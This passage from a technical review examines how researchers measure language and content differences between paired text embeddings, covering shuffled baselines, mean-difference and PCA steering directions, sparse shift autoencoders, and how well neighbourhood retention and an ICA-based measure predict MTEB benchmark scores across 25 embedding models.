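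An experiment in the same study shows why it matters when the pairs are shuffled. Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the whole vector of a sentence's Spanish translation from both the sentence and its English paraphrase. The two became much more similar, even in early layers where they had little in common, because both now contained the same subtracted vector. Shuffling the pairs after the subtraction would remove this similarity, so it would look like a real pair-specific signal. Subtracting the translation of an unrelated sentence from both would show that the similarity is artificial, because it would still appear.

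### Designing a good shuffle

Every shuffle breaks some properties of the data and keeps others, and the ones it keeps determine what it tests. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) makes this point about brain recordings and concludes that no method is best for every question. A plain shuffle of text pairs keeps every embedding intact and changes only how they are paired.

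The shuffle should move whole texts, even when the measure uses a table of similarities between them. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in monkey visual cortex, avoids shuffling the individual entries of such a table because this would destroy its structure and make the baseline too easy to beat. For instance, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A and C can't be very far apart, but shuffling the entries can break this constraint.

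With K shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so one shuffle can't give a value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. Gröger and colleagues found that the threshold stabilized after about 50 shuffles and the calibrated scores after 100 to 200, and they recommend at least 200. The extra shuffles take little compute because they reuse the same embeddings. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap.

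A shuffled baseline should contain no true pairs, but a random shuffle leaves one in place on average, whatever the size of the dataset. One pair is negligible among 5,000 but slightly more than 1 percent of SummEval. Random partners that are equivalent to the true ones can be a bigger problem. The sentences in the syntax study share only 96 sequences of parts of speech, so at least 1 percent of random partners have the right syntax by chance. In a translation dataset, duplicate sentences would have the same effect, so it makes sense to remove them before shuffling.

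Excluding true pairs from the shuffles gives a cleaner baseline for describing effect size, which is how Fournier and colleagues used it. For an exact p-value, it is better to allow them, because the guarantee that Gröger and colleagues prove depends on the observed pairing being as likely as any other when there is no real relation. The observed pairing must therefore be one of the possible shuffles.

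If researchers select the best layer for the true pairs, they should also select the best layer for each shuffle, because otherwise the baseline is generally too low. Each shuffle should use the same pairing at every layer. The objection from Shi and colleagues is a good reason to report results for a fixed layer as well. Any other setting chosen by search should also be chosen again for each shuffle. Myntti and colleagues tried nine neighbourhood sizes and reported results for 10 neighbours, which was among the best three sizes for every dataset. All nine sizes supported their conclusions, so the choice probably matters little there.

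**Shuffling within topic or length.** A plain shuffle may pair a question about cooking with an answer about tax law, so any model that encodes topic will beat that baseline, even if it does not encode which answer belongs to which question. Suppose 1,000 pairs fall into 10 equal topics and a model encodes only the topic. Each text's 10 nearest neighbours are then random picks from the 99 others on its topic, and partners share about 10 percent of them, compared with 1 percent under a plain shuffle. Shuffling within topics also gives about 10 percent, so the comparison correctly shows no evidence that the model encodes anything more specific than topic. Unlike the plain baseline, the within-topic baseline can differ between models, because some separate topics more clearly than others.

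In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared models of electrical brain activity with vision and language models, using recordings of people watching a television series. Neighbouring moments are alike in both the recordings and the video, so a plain shuffle would set the baseline too low. The researchers instead shifted one sequence in time relative to the other, which breaks the match but keeps each sequence in order. For one family of brain models, the raw neighbour overlap with a vision model rose with model size, but the baseline rose at a similar rate, so the excess over it didn't consistently increase.

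Narrower groups make the test stricter but leave more true pairs in place, because a random shuffle keeps an average of one true pair per group. If we divided SummEval's 80 pairs into 16 groups of five by topic and length, about 16 pairs, or 20 percent, would keep their true partners. Excluding true pairs is therefore much more important when shuffling within groups than in a plain shuffle. Excluding them also limits how small the groups can be, since a group of two has only one wrong pairing and repeating the shuffle would add nothing.

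## Other linear decompositions of difference vectors

Myntti and colleagues fit ICA to the texts and subtract afterwards, whereas many researchers subtract first and then look for directions in the differences. Most of these researchers want to steer a generative model, which means adding a vector to its hidden states to change what it writes. Their pairs usually consist of a prompt that shows some behaviour and one that doesn't. The same calculations work on translation pairs, but they often include subtracting the mean, which can remove the difference between the languages.

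### The mean difference

The simplest method is to average the difference vectors. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proved that no other single offset has a smaller mean squared distance from the differences. If every difference is the same vector, the average equals that vector. But any set of vectors has an average, even if they have no direction in common. For example, the differences (3, 0) and (−3, 0) average to (0, 0), which describes neither pair.

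Re-pairing the texts doesn't change the average difference, so the method doesn't need pairs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) calculates this difference from two separate sets of prompts, which can differ in size.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the mean difference to single words in eight European languages. They used each word's unembedding vector, which a model compares with its hidden state to score the word as the next token. For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between words and their translations. They then recomputed this average with one word pair left out at a time and measured how far the left-out pair's difference pointed along it. In Qwen3-4B, the values for translations were mostly positive, while those for random word pairs centred on zero. The separation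 was clear for English and French but weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish.

This is good evidence that a language offset carries over to new words, but testing whether the translations have to be correct would require a baseline of shuffled translations.

The 28 offsets also overlap for arithmetic reasons. If each language has a fixed average vector, every offset is the difference between two of eight averages, so all 28 fit into seven dimensions. If the averages were equally far apart, the English-French and English-German offsets would have a cosine of 0.5, and offsets with no language in common would be perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues found that offsets with no language in common were roughly perpendicular after rescaling the space to remove correlations across the vocabulary. The exceptions are more informative because they followed known relationships between languages.

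### Centring deletes a constant offset

*Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced a method that applies PCA to the difference vectors and uses the first principal component as the concept's direction. It reports that this can work better than other ways of applying PCA when the texts in each pair differ only in the concept of interest.

PCA finds directions of variance around the mean, so it normally starts by subtracting the average difference. If every difference is the same, this leaves only zeros, and as Im and Li point out, the first principal component is then undefined. If other things vary across the differences, PCA returns one of them instead of the shared difference.

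Suppose four translation pairs have the difference vectors (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). The first number is the change in language and the second is the change in formality, so formality rises in two pairs and falls in the other two.

| Method | Vectors after preparation | Direction found |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, −1) | (2, 0), language |
| PCA with centring | (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, −1) | (0, 1), formality |
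| PCA with every second sign reversed | (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) | (1, 0), language |

The remedy in the last row is to reverse the sign of every second difference, as *Representation Engineering* does when it looks for the direction of a behaviour such as honesty. A constant offset v then appears as v and −v equally often, so its mean is zero and centring does not remove it. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* chooses the signs at random, which works almost as well with many pairs but is risky with few. With five pairs, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all the signs agree, in which case centring removes the offset completely.

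Reversing signs doesn't guarantee that PCA will rank language first. In the example, language has a variance of 4 and formality a variance of 1. If formality changed by 3 instead of 1, its variance would be 9 and PCA would rank it above language, while the mean difference would still be (2, 0).

Descriptions of the method differ on this step. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes PCA on centred differences, followed by a majority vote over labelled examples to choose the direction's sign. The vote can correct the sign, but it can't restore an offset removed by centring. The paper also mentions earlier reports that the mean difference often recovers directions better than PCA.

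Im and Li's experiments agree. They steered Llama-7B-Chat towards seven behaviours and tested it on questions with two possible answers. Average accuracy was 75 percent with the mean difference, 53 percent with PCA on the differences, and 57 percent with a vector from a trained classifier. Their formula for PCA gives all the differences the same sign, so these results don't show how well the sign-reversed version would have done. In their plot for corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), the positive and negative examples differ in a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA vector, as language and formality do in the second row of the table.

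ICA fitted to the raw differences would lose a constant offset in the same way. If half the differences had their signs reversed, the offset would take two equally common values, so ICA could find it even if another component had a larger variance. Pooling the texts, as Myntti and colleagues do, has a similar effect because the pool contains equal numbers of texts in each language.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

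PCA also forces its directions to be perpendicular, although the directions of two concepts need not be. Joshi and colleagues designed the sparse shift autoencoder for pairs in which several unknown concepts change at once. It does not require perpendicular directions and relies instead on the assumption that most concepts stay the same within a pair.

The method's underlying model extends z = Ac, in which the vector z is a linear function of the concept values c. Let S be the set of concepts that change in a given pair, and let V be the union of these sets over all pairs. If A_V is the matrix of the columns of A for the concepts in V, the difference vector d is A_V times the changes in those concepts. Concepts outside V cancel, so the method doesn't have to account for every concept the language model represents.

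The autoencoder turns d into a short list of numbers, the code, and then rebuilds d from it:

code = W_e(d − b_d) + b_e

rebuilt d = W_d × code + b_d.

W_e and W_d are matrices, and b_e and b_d are fixed vectors called biases. Both steps are affine, and the code may contain negative numbers, so a single entry can represent a change or its reverse. Each column of W_d is a candidate direction for one concept.

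The goal is to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt differences while keeping the average number of nonzero code entries below a limit β. Each entry's contribution to this count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the entry moves away from zero, which makes the count unsuitable for gradient-based training. Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute values instead. They also rescale the columns of W_d to length 1 after every step, because the autoencoder could otherwise meet the limit by shrinking the code and enlarging the columns.

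### What the identifiability results guarantee

A method is identifiable if, with enough data, it must recover the true factors apart from harmless ambiguities such as their order and scale. Joshi and colleagues prove two results about their method.

Without the sparsity limit, a perfect autoencoder recovers the space spanned by the varying concepts, but each learned direction may mix several of them. If the varying concepts are language and formality, for example, the autoencoder identifies the plane containing their two directions but not the directions themselves. This result assumes that the concepts are linearly encoded, that no varying concept's direction is a linear combination of the others, and that the observed changes cover every dimension of V.

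When the sparsity limit is set to the true average number of changes, each learned direction corresponds to exactly one concept, up to order and scale, under two more assumptions about the pairs. First, for every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together include changes in all the other concepts. Second, the sizes of the changes must vary continuously, so that they don't cancel exactly or take only a few fixed values.

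To see why sparsity helps, suppose a third of the pairs change only language, a third only formality, and a third both. With the true directions, the code needs an average of 4/3 nonzero numbers per pair. If the learned directions are instead language and "formality minus language", a pair that changes only formality needs both, because the language direction has to be added back. The average rises to 5/3, which exceeds the limit. The continuity assumption matters for pairs that change both, because an exact cancellation there would remove a nonzero number and make the wrong directions look sparser.

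The assumptions allow concepts to be correlated, and even allow all but one to change in every pair, but they don't allow two concepts to change only together.

### Experiments on word pairs

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on about 100 to 200 word pairs per dataset, using the final hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They scored it by matching learned dimensions with known concepts and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The table gives the Gemma results for the datasets that involve language. Gemma Scope is a collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on large amounts of general text. The linear probe is a classifier trained with concept labels.

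| What changes in the pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| Language, gender or both | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| English-French in half, English-German in half | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |

The advantage is modest with only English and French, but large when German is added. On Pythia, however, the new method scored only about 0.01 higher on these three datasets than a sparse autoencoder pretrained on general text, a difference smaller than the standard deviations of the new method's scores (0.04 to 0.07). On the French and German pairs, for example, it scored 0.709 and the pretrained autoencoder scored 0.697. The large advantage on Gemma may therefore depend on the model or on the autoencoder used for comparison.

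The score also depends on the length of the code. In a separate test on the English-French pairs, it was 0.990 when the code had as many entries as varying concepts, and 0.761 when it had more. The number of varying concepts in real text is unknown. The main experiments also used long codes but scored 0.912, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Longer codes gave better steering despite their lower scores, which suggests that the score doesn't fully measure how useful the directions are.

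Synthetic data tests the theory most cleanly because the true concepts are known and the changes are designed to meet the assumptions. With ten concepts, up to seven of which changed in a pair, the score was 0.993, compared with 0.769 for an affine autoencoder without the sparsity limit.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether an English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations worked on household objects. They added it to the English vectors for those objects and measured the cosine similarity between the results and the French vectors. The direction from the sparse shift autoencoder transferred well, while those from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. This is the most relevant result for translation, although it concerns single words in a generative model rather than sentences in an embedding model.

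### Why a translation corpus breaks the assumptions

Language changes in every pair of a translation corpus. The diversity assumption requires any other change, such as in formality or length, to occur in some pairs without a change of language, so it holds only if only language changes. Even then, a fixed offset violates the requirement that changes vary continuously in size.

These are sufficient conditions, so the method could still work when they fail. But a small example shows that the failure can do real damage. Suppose language changes by 2 in every pair, and formality changes by 2 in half of them and not at all in the rest:

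| Learned directions | Code when only language changes | Code when both change | Average nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language; formality | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 1.5 |
| Language; language plus formality | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |

Both solutions reconstruct the differences perfectly, but the one with a mixed direction is sparser, so the sparsity limit that was supposed to separate the concepts favours combining them.

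If the changes in formality vary continuously in size, the codes in the second row would no longer cancel neatly, and the language direction would be correct. The formality direction could still contain any amount of language, because every code already includes language and adjusting its value adds no entry.

The autoencoder can also store a constant language offset in its decoder bias, b_d, which it adds to every rebuilt difference. The code then has to describe only formality, and the average number of nonzero entries falls to 0.5. No column of W_d represents the offset, so a researcher who looked only at the columns might conclude that the method had missed language. Joshi and colleagues' proofs don't cover this case because they treat the encoder and decoder as matrices without biases. For translation pairs, it would make sense to remove b_d or inspect it along with the columns.

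Adding English paraphrases of English sentences and French paraphrases of French ones would help more, because it would provide pairs in which formality changes but language doesn't. In the dataset that mixes language and gender, a third of the pairs already change only gender. Some of its pairs also go from French to English, so a constant bias can't absorb the change of language. Reversing half the pairs in an ordinary translation corpus would also keep the bias from absorbing that change, but every pair would still change language.

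Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers could also pair texts at random. In a collection that is half English and half French, about half of these pairs would be in the same language. But almost everything else would change, and under the theory the number of varying concepts can't exceed the number of dimensions in the vectors. A few thousand dimensions may not be enough for everything that can differ between two unrelated sentences.

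### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders misread differences

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows why the active features are misleading when an ordinary sparse autoencoder is applied to a difference vector. Many such autoencoders are publicly available, but they are trained on the hidden states of single texts.

They averaged the difference vectors from 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B and passed the average through a Gemma Scope autoencoder. They also passed a vector of zeros through the autoencoder, which should have produced no active features. Four of the five most active features were the same for both vectors. The strongest feature had a value of 95.0 for the averaged difference and 89.1 for the zeros.

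This happens because hidden states contain large default components whatever the text, and the autoencoder learns biases to cancel them. For the strongest feature, the bias was about 86, which brought the total for a typical hidden state close to zero. Subtracting one hidden state from another removes the default components, but the autoencoder still adds the bias, so the feature appears strongly active. Scaling up the difference vector doesn't help, because it can't restore the removed components. The same problem would arise for a translation pair, since both hidden states contain the defaults.

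Another problem is that an ordinary sparse autoencoder sets every negative feature value to zero. This is reasonable for a single text, where a feature is either present or absent, but the difference between two texts can include the loss of a feature. From English to French, for example, a feature for English text should fall as one for French text rises, but the autoencoder can represent only the rise. In Mayne and colleagues' pairs, 51.2 percent of the features active on either side were more active on the negative side, so direct decomposition may miss about half of what changes.

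A decrease in one feature can even appear as an increase in an unrelated one. One feature in their study was active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones. Its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of another feature, which was rarely active on either set. Moving away from the first direction means moving towards the second, so the autoencoder's output showed an increase in the second feature.

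Mayne and colleagues proposed decomposing each text separately and then subtracting the feature values. This keeps the autoencoder on the kind of input it was trained for and allows negative differences. However, each difference then contains the reconstruction errors of both texts. Mayne and colleagues left testing this method to future work.

### Autoencoders trained on the differences

Another remedy is to train the autoencoder on difference vectors, as Joshi and colleagues do. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) applies this approach to the differences between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning. The biases then suit the inputs, but the encoder still sets negative values to zero, so a rise and a fall in the same concept need two features. The decoder's bias could also absorb any change that is the same for all texts.

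Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, removed that bias and didn't centre the data, so their autoencoder must build each difference entirely from its learned directions. They used only 16 directions, with four active per difference on average. They mainly aimed to split a mean difference into meaningful parts. In one contrast, they compared answers to medical research questions with answers to general instructions. Since these texts don't come in pairs, they matched each token's hidden state with its nearest neighbour from the other set.

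To test a direction, they added it to the model's hidden states and generated answers to 128 instructions. A language model named the main concept that each answer had gained, and they measured consistency as the average similarity between these concepts. The selected directions were on average more consistent than the mean difference in seven of the eight combinations of contrast, model and layer. For Qwen2.5-7B on medical text at the later layer, for example, their consistency was 0.329, compared with 0.205 for the mean difference. Part of the improvement came from selection, because individual difference vectors that went through the same filter also did better than the mean difference.

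Hiramatsu and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA. For the medical contrast, it gave 13 usable directions, compared with 14 from the autoencoder. Most of the 13 were medical, but some concerned climate change and neural networks. A simple linear method therefore finds many of the same themes, along with some less relevant ones.

For translation, removing the bias forces the learned directions to represent the language offset, which b_d could otherwise absorb. But the autoencoder may spread the offset over several directions, as in the example where one direction was language and the other was language plus formality. If the corpus covers different subjects, the autoencoder might learn "French and cooking" and "French and law" instead of a single direction for French. A large mean difference, combined with several directions that all point partly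 along it, would be a sign of this splitting.

The table compares the methods on a corpus in which language adds nearly the same offset to every pair:

| Method | Fitted to | Main assumption | Keeps the offset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Differences, or two unpaired sets | One offset describes all pairs | Yes |
| PCA with centring | Differences | The concept varies most between pairs | No |
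| PCA with half the signs reversed | Differences | The offset is larger than other changes | Yes, apart from sign and length |
| ICA on pooled texts | Individual texts | Components are independent and non-Gaussian | Yes |
| ICA with centring | Differences | Changes are independent and non-Gaussian | No |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Differences | Changes are sparse and diverse | Yes, but possibly in the bias |
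| Ordinary sparse autoencoder, applied directly | Individual texts | Differences resemble hidden states | Unreliably |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder, decomposing before subtracting | Individual texts | It rebuilds both texts accurately | Yes, with errors from both texts |
| Sparse autoencoder without centring or decoder bias | Differences | A few directions, only ever added, are enough | Yes, but possibly mixed with other changes |

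## When the measures predict benchmark performance

A geometric measure helps in choosing a model only if models with higher values also do better at the task. Myntti and colleagues tested this for neighbourhood retention and for the ICA peak, which they measured with the Gini coefficient of the paired differences. For translation, both measures rank the models in almost the same order as the benchmark. For other tasks, one or both often fail to match the benchmark's ranking, and much of this pattern follows from how each benchmark is scored.

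### Counting shared neighbours

Neighbourhood retention is the neighbour overlap described earlier, applied to partner texts. If K(t) is the set of pairs whose texts are among the k nearest to t on its own side of the dataset, and K(t′) is the same for its partner t′, then

Retₖ = (1/N) Σ |K(t) ∩ K(t′)| / k,

where the sum runs over all N pairs. Here is an invented example with five pairs, k = 2 and embeddings of only one number:

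| Pair | English position | French position | Nearest in English | Nearest in French | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | B, C | B, E | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 21 | A, C | A, C | 1 |
| C | 4 | 24 | B, D | B, D | 1 |
| D | 6 | 26 | C, E | B, C | 0.5 |
| E | 9 | 17 | C, D | A, B | 0 |

The average is 0.6. Four French sentences are 20 above their English partners, and this offset does not affect the average because it shifts all four equally. Only E is out of place, at 17 instead of 29, but it also lowers the values for A and D because it is a neighbour of D in English and of A in French.

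Rotations do not lower retention either. In the earlier example where each French sentence was its English partner turned by 90 degrees, the pairs had no common offset, but their retention with k = 2 was 1. High retention with a weak peak can therefore mean that the two sides have the same arrangement without a common direction between them.

*Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (Lin and Smith, 2019) uses shared neighbours to compare two models on the same texts. Myntti and colleagues adapted the idea to compare two sets of texts in one model. They describe retention as the fraction of neighbours that partners share, but their printed formula uses the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. With k = 10 and five shared neighbours, the fraction is 0.5 and the Jaccard overlap is 0.33.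 The choice could reverse the ranking of two models with nearly equal retention, but it would rarely have a larger effect.

### Twenty-five models and five datasets

The 25 models range in size from potion-base-8M (8 million parameters) to Qwen3-Embedding-8B (7.6 billion) and include three closed models from Google and OpenAI. Their average scores on the multilingual MTEB leaderboard range from 35.2 to 70.6. Myntti and colleagues took most task scores from the benchmark's official repository and ran the evaluation themselves where the repository had only an average over languages. For WebFAQ they left out seven models that were closed or too expensive to evaluate, so those correlations come from 18 models.

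| Dataset | Pairs | Languages | Pairs per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba | English sentence and translation | 10 | 5,000 |
| ARCChallenge | Science question and answer | 1 | 937 |
| WebFAQ | Question and answer from a website's FAQ page | 13 | 5,000 |
| RTE3 | Statement and contradiction | 4 | 90 |
| SummEval | News article and summary | 1 | 80 |

They embedded every dataset with and without a prompt. Without prompts, the Spearman correlations with the benchmark scores were as follows, using 10 neighbours for retention and 32 components for ICA:

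| Dataset | Neighbourhood retention | ICA peak |
|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba | 0.888 to 0.968 | 0.796 to 0.945 |
| ARCChallenge | 0.890 | 0.810 |
| WebFAQ | 0.620 to 0.953 | −0.158 to 0.756 |
| RTE3 | −0.230 to 0.389 | 0.414 to 0.706 |
| SummEval | 0.643 | 0.178 |

Myntti and colleagues conclude that tasks differ in how linearly models encode them and in how much they depend on local structure. The differences in the table may also come from the scoring, since the five scores measure different things and one doesn't involve the pairs at all.

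### What each score rewards

On Tatoeba, a model that represents the content of translations in nearly the same way will usually match them correctly, give them the same neighbours in both languages, and show small differences between them outside the language component. All three numbers should therefore rise together.

*RAR-b* (Xiao, Hudson and Al Moubayed, 2024) turned ARCChallenge, originally a multiple-choice exam, into a search task with 1,172 test questions and a pool of 9,350 candidate answers taken from all the questions in the dataset. The usual MTEB score for search is nDCG@10. Each question has one correct answer, so it scores 1/log₂(1 + rank) if that answer is among the top ten results and 0 otherwise. An answer ranked first scores 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29.

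The answers average only five words, so a model has to place an answer such as "a worm" near the right question with little shared vocabulary. A model that groups questions about soil animals together and their answers together will have high retention and a better chance of ranking the right answer near the top. The arrangement of the nearest texts seems to matter, because the correlation falls from 0.890 to 0.781 when the neighbourhood grows from 10 texts to 94.

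The WebFAQ benchmark works the same way in each language, using natural questions and answers collected from web pages (*WebFAQ*, Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues, 2025). Retention again predicts performance well, but the peak doesn't. The difference between a question and its answer varies from pair to pair, so it isn't obvious why even a good model would concentrate these differences in one component.

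RTE3 is different because a model can score higher by placing contradictory texts farther apart. The task includes contradictions and entailing pairs, in which one text follows from the other. The benchmark sorts all the pairs by cosine similarity and calculates average precision, which is highest when every entailing pair ranks above every contradiction. Suppose two entailing pairs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a contradiction has 0.8. Precision is 1 at the first entailing pair and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83. If the contradiction's similarity drops to 0.6, the average rises to 1, even though the entailing pairs' similarities haven't changed.

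Myntti and colleagues measured only contradictions, which a good model should embed far apart. "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed" share a subject, so a model that embeds them almost identically will give them the same neighbours and still do badly on the benchmark. This is why retention predicts performance poorly. The peak correlates moderately with performance, which fits the earlier explanation that it reflects a general separation between the two sides.

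SummEval has a more basic mismatch. Myntti and colleagues paired each news article with its best-rated summary, but the task, as Muennighoff and colleagues describe it, doesn't require the model to embed the article. The model embeds only machine-written and human-written summaries. The benchmark takes each machine summary's highest similarity to any human summary, and the final score is the correlation between these similarities and human ratings of the machine summaries.

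SummEval also separated models poorly in the original benchmark. Scores ranged from 23.3 to 31.6, and GloVe, which averages fixed word vectors, scored 28.9 while a model with 5.8 billion parameters scored 24.8. Given this poor separation, a retention correlation of 0.643 is surprisingly high. It may reflect general model quality, which would affect both retention and SummEval scores without any direct link between them. The weak result for the peak provides very little evidence about whether models encode summarisation linearly.

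### Prompts change the geometry, and sometimes the score

Myntti and colleagues used the same prompt for all 25 models on each dataset. On ARCChallenge, adding the prompt raised the correlation from 0.890 to 0.945 for retention and from 0.810 to 0.840 for the peak. But adding a prompt lowered the correlation for retention in nine of the ten Tatoeba languages and all 13 WebFAQ languages.

They suggest that prompting helped on ARCChallenge because their prompt was the one the benchmark uses. This is plausible, since a measurement should work best on the embeddings that produced the score. But the prompt's benefit for the peak depends on the number of components. With 64 instead of 32, the prompt lowered the peak's correlation with ARCChallenge from 0.732 to 0.669.

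Matching the official conditions for every model would take more than one prompt. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt formats the benchmark had to support to reproduce published scores. E5 models need "query:" or "passage:" before the text, Nomic models use prompts that vary with the type of task, and some models use prompts for both queries and passages while others use them only for queries. The BGE models scored much worse until the benchmark supported their prefixes. If such a model is measured without its prefix, the result and the official score come from different embeddings.

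Prompts can strengthen the correlation between the measures and benchmark performance without improving the models. Xiao and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions often did better on reasoning tasks without prompts. Prompting could lower every model's benchmark score and still bring the ranking by score closer to the ranking by the measure.

### How much of the translation result is built in

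Bitext mining is a nearest-neighbour task, so its 0.97 correlation with neighbourhood retention is less surprising than it looks. Both scores come from distances between the same kinds of embeddings, and both would be perfect if every sentence had the same embedding as its translation.

A model can still score high on retention and low on mining, or the reverse. In the rotated example, retention is perfect, but mining gets none of the four pairs right because every English sentence is closest to the wrong French one. Mining can be accurate while retention is low if each sentence is closest to its translation but the two have different neighbors. The high correlations show that the 25 models rarely follow either pattern, probably because contrastive training on translation pairs brings the two sentences in each pair together, which improves both scores.

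The peak's link to the score is less direct but has the same source. In the idealised translations, the Gini coefficient depended on how closely partners agreed in content, and mining depends on this too. The peak and the score could therefore correlate at 0.9 even if the language difference itself contributed nothing to performance.

We could check this by splitting the Gini coefficient into its parts, as with the shuffling results, and correlating each with the benchmark score. If the average height of the 31 smaller components predicts the score as well as the full coefficient does, the linear encoding of language adds nothing to the prediction.

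### English-only models and the size of the correlations

Eight of the 25 models are built for English: bge-base-en-v1.5, two Jina models, e5-small, potion-base-8M, granite-125m-english, gte-small and the first snowflake-arctic-l. Their averages on the multilingual leaderboard range from 35.2 to 44.1, while the other 17 all average at least 47.2. On a task such as matching Finnish and English sentences, a model that can't read Finnish is likely to rank near the bottom by any measure.

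This alone can produce a substantial correlation. If the eight English models take the last eight places in both rankings and the order within each group is random, the expected Spearman correlation is about 0.65, even though the measure doesn't predict how the multilingual models rank against each other. The squared distances of the 25 ranks from their mean add up to 1,300, and the gap between the groups accounts for 850 of that, which gives 850/1,300.

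The observed correlations are higher, so some correlation remains within the groups. Under the same assumption, retention's 0.968 for Finnish requires a pooled within-group correlation of about 0.91, which is still excellent. The peak's 0.796 for French requires only about 0.41. These figures are rough, because English models may handle some French and the groups probably overlap in that language. The within-group correlation matters to someone choosing between two multilingual models, but Myntti and colleagues don't report it.

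The paper notes that multilingual models outperform their English counterparts, and it deliberately includes both kinds to get a wide range of ability. This is a reasonable way to test whether the measures are related to benchmark performance at all, but it makes the relationship look stronger than it would among the models a multilingual user would consider.

**Related models.** The 25 models come from about a dozen model series or developers, including four E5 models and two each from Jina, Granite and Qwen. Models in a series often share training data and methods, so they aren't fully independent observations. Biologists have the same problem with related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that n species on an evolutionary tree usually carry less information than n independent observations, and that ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow.

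Nobody has estimated the effective number of embedding models, but treating each of the 12 series or developers as one observation gives a pessimistic bound. The approximate 95 percent interval for SummEval's retention correlation of 0.643 then widens from 0.33–0.83 to 0.11–0.89. The interval for the peak on German RTE3, where the correlation is 0.525, widens to include zero. The best Tatoeba results remain clearly positive. However, the results for the ten Tatoeba languages aren't independent, because they all come from the same 25 models.

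Myntti and colleagues point out that many models are nearly perfect at German-English mining, where retention has its lowest correlation with Tatoeba scores. When a dozen models score within a point of each other, tiny differences decide their ranking, and we can't expect any measure to reproduce it.

English WebFAQ is a clearer case because 14 of the 18 models score about equally well and the other four score poorly, with none in between. If both rankings placed those four last in the same order and the other 14 in random order, the expected correlation would be 0.53. Retention's actual correlation is 0.620, so most of it could come from identifying the four weak models. Apart from that split, the English scores differ little, so the result doesn't show that retention works worse for English.

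According to Chung and colleagues, the highest-ranked models on the older English leaderboard got there by training on benchmark tasks. A model that never sees the test questions can still learn from training data drawn from the same source. Chung and colleagues now report a zero-shot score, 1 − n_train/n_total, which is the share of benchmark datasets that a model did not train on. For e5-mistral-7b-instruct, it is 95 percent on the newer English benchmark. Training of this kind could improve both the geometry and the score on a particular dataset, and the correlation between them would then partly measure the model's familiarity with that dataset.

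### The WebFAQ reversals

The WebFAQ results vary so much that the average over languages would be misleading. These are the unprompted correlations for all 13:

| Language | Retention | Peak, 32 components | Peak, 64 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.889 | 0.756 | 0.595 |
| French | 0.878 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Finnish | 0.953 | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| Japanese | 0.864 | 0.643 | 0.659 |
| Italian | 0.907 | 0.626 | 0.748 |
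| Vietnamese | 0.936 | 0.558 | 0.490 |
| Ukrainian | 0.942 | 0.360 | −0.026 |
| Bulgarian | 0.926 | 0.286 | −0.478 |
| Chinese | 0.891 | 0.257 | 0.298 |
| English | 0.620 | 0.255 | 0.290 |
| Hindi | 0.909 | 0.152 | −0.294 |
| Greek | 0.946 | −0.106 | −0.300 |
| Persian | 0.934 | −0.158 | −0.552 |

With 64 components, the correlations for Bulgarian and Persian are significantly negative, so models with more concentrated differences tend to do worse. Myntti and colleagues say that the results with 64 components support the same conclusions. The Tatoeba results do, since every correlation stays between 0.838 and 0.937. But a correlation of −0.552 on WebFAQ does not seem to support the idea that more concentrated differences go with better performance, and it is unclear how one would use the measure there.

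The correlation seems to depend partly on script. Apart from Japanese, all the languages with a correlation above 0.5 use the Latin alphabet, while the five with negative correlations use other scripts. This suggests that the English models, which are eight of the 18 here, may be responsible. If they had higher Gini coefficients than the multilingual models in Persian but lower ones in German, the group difference alone could reverse the sign of the correlation.

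A model that can't read Persian may have a high coefficient because of the shape of its components' distributions, which can raise the coefficient under any pairing. Japanese doesn't fit this explanation, and Myntti and colleagues suggest instead that models encode the relation between questions and answers differently across languages. Plotting the coefficients separately for English and multilingual models would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

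Retention gives consistent results despite the same mix of models. Even so, if the eight English models ranked below the other ten in both rankings, the expected correlation among all 18 would be 0.74, even with random order within each group. The lowest correlation for a language other than English, 0.864 for Japanese, would then require a correlation of only about 0.47 within the groups.

### Alignment with English as a predictor

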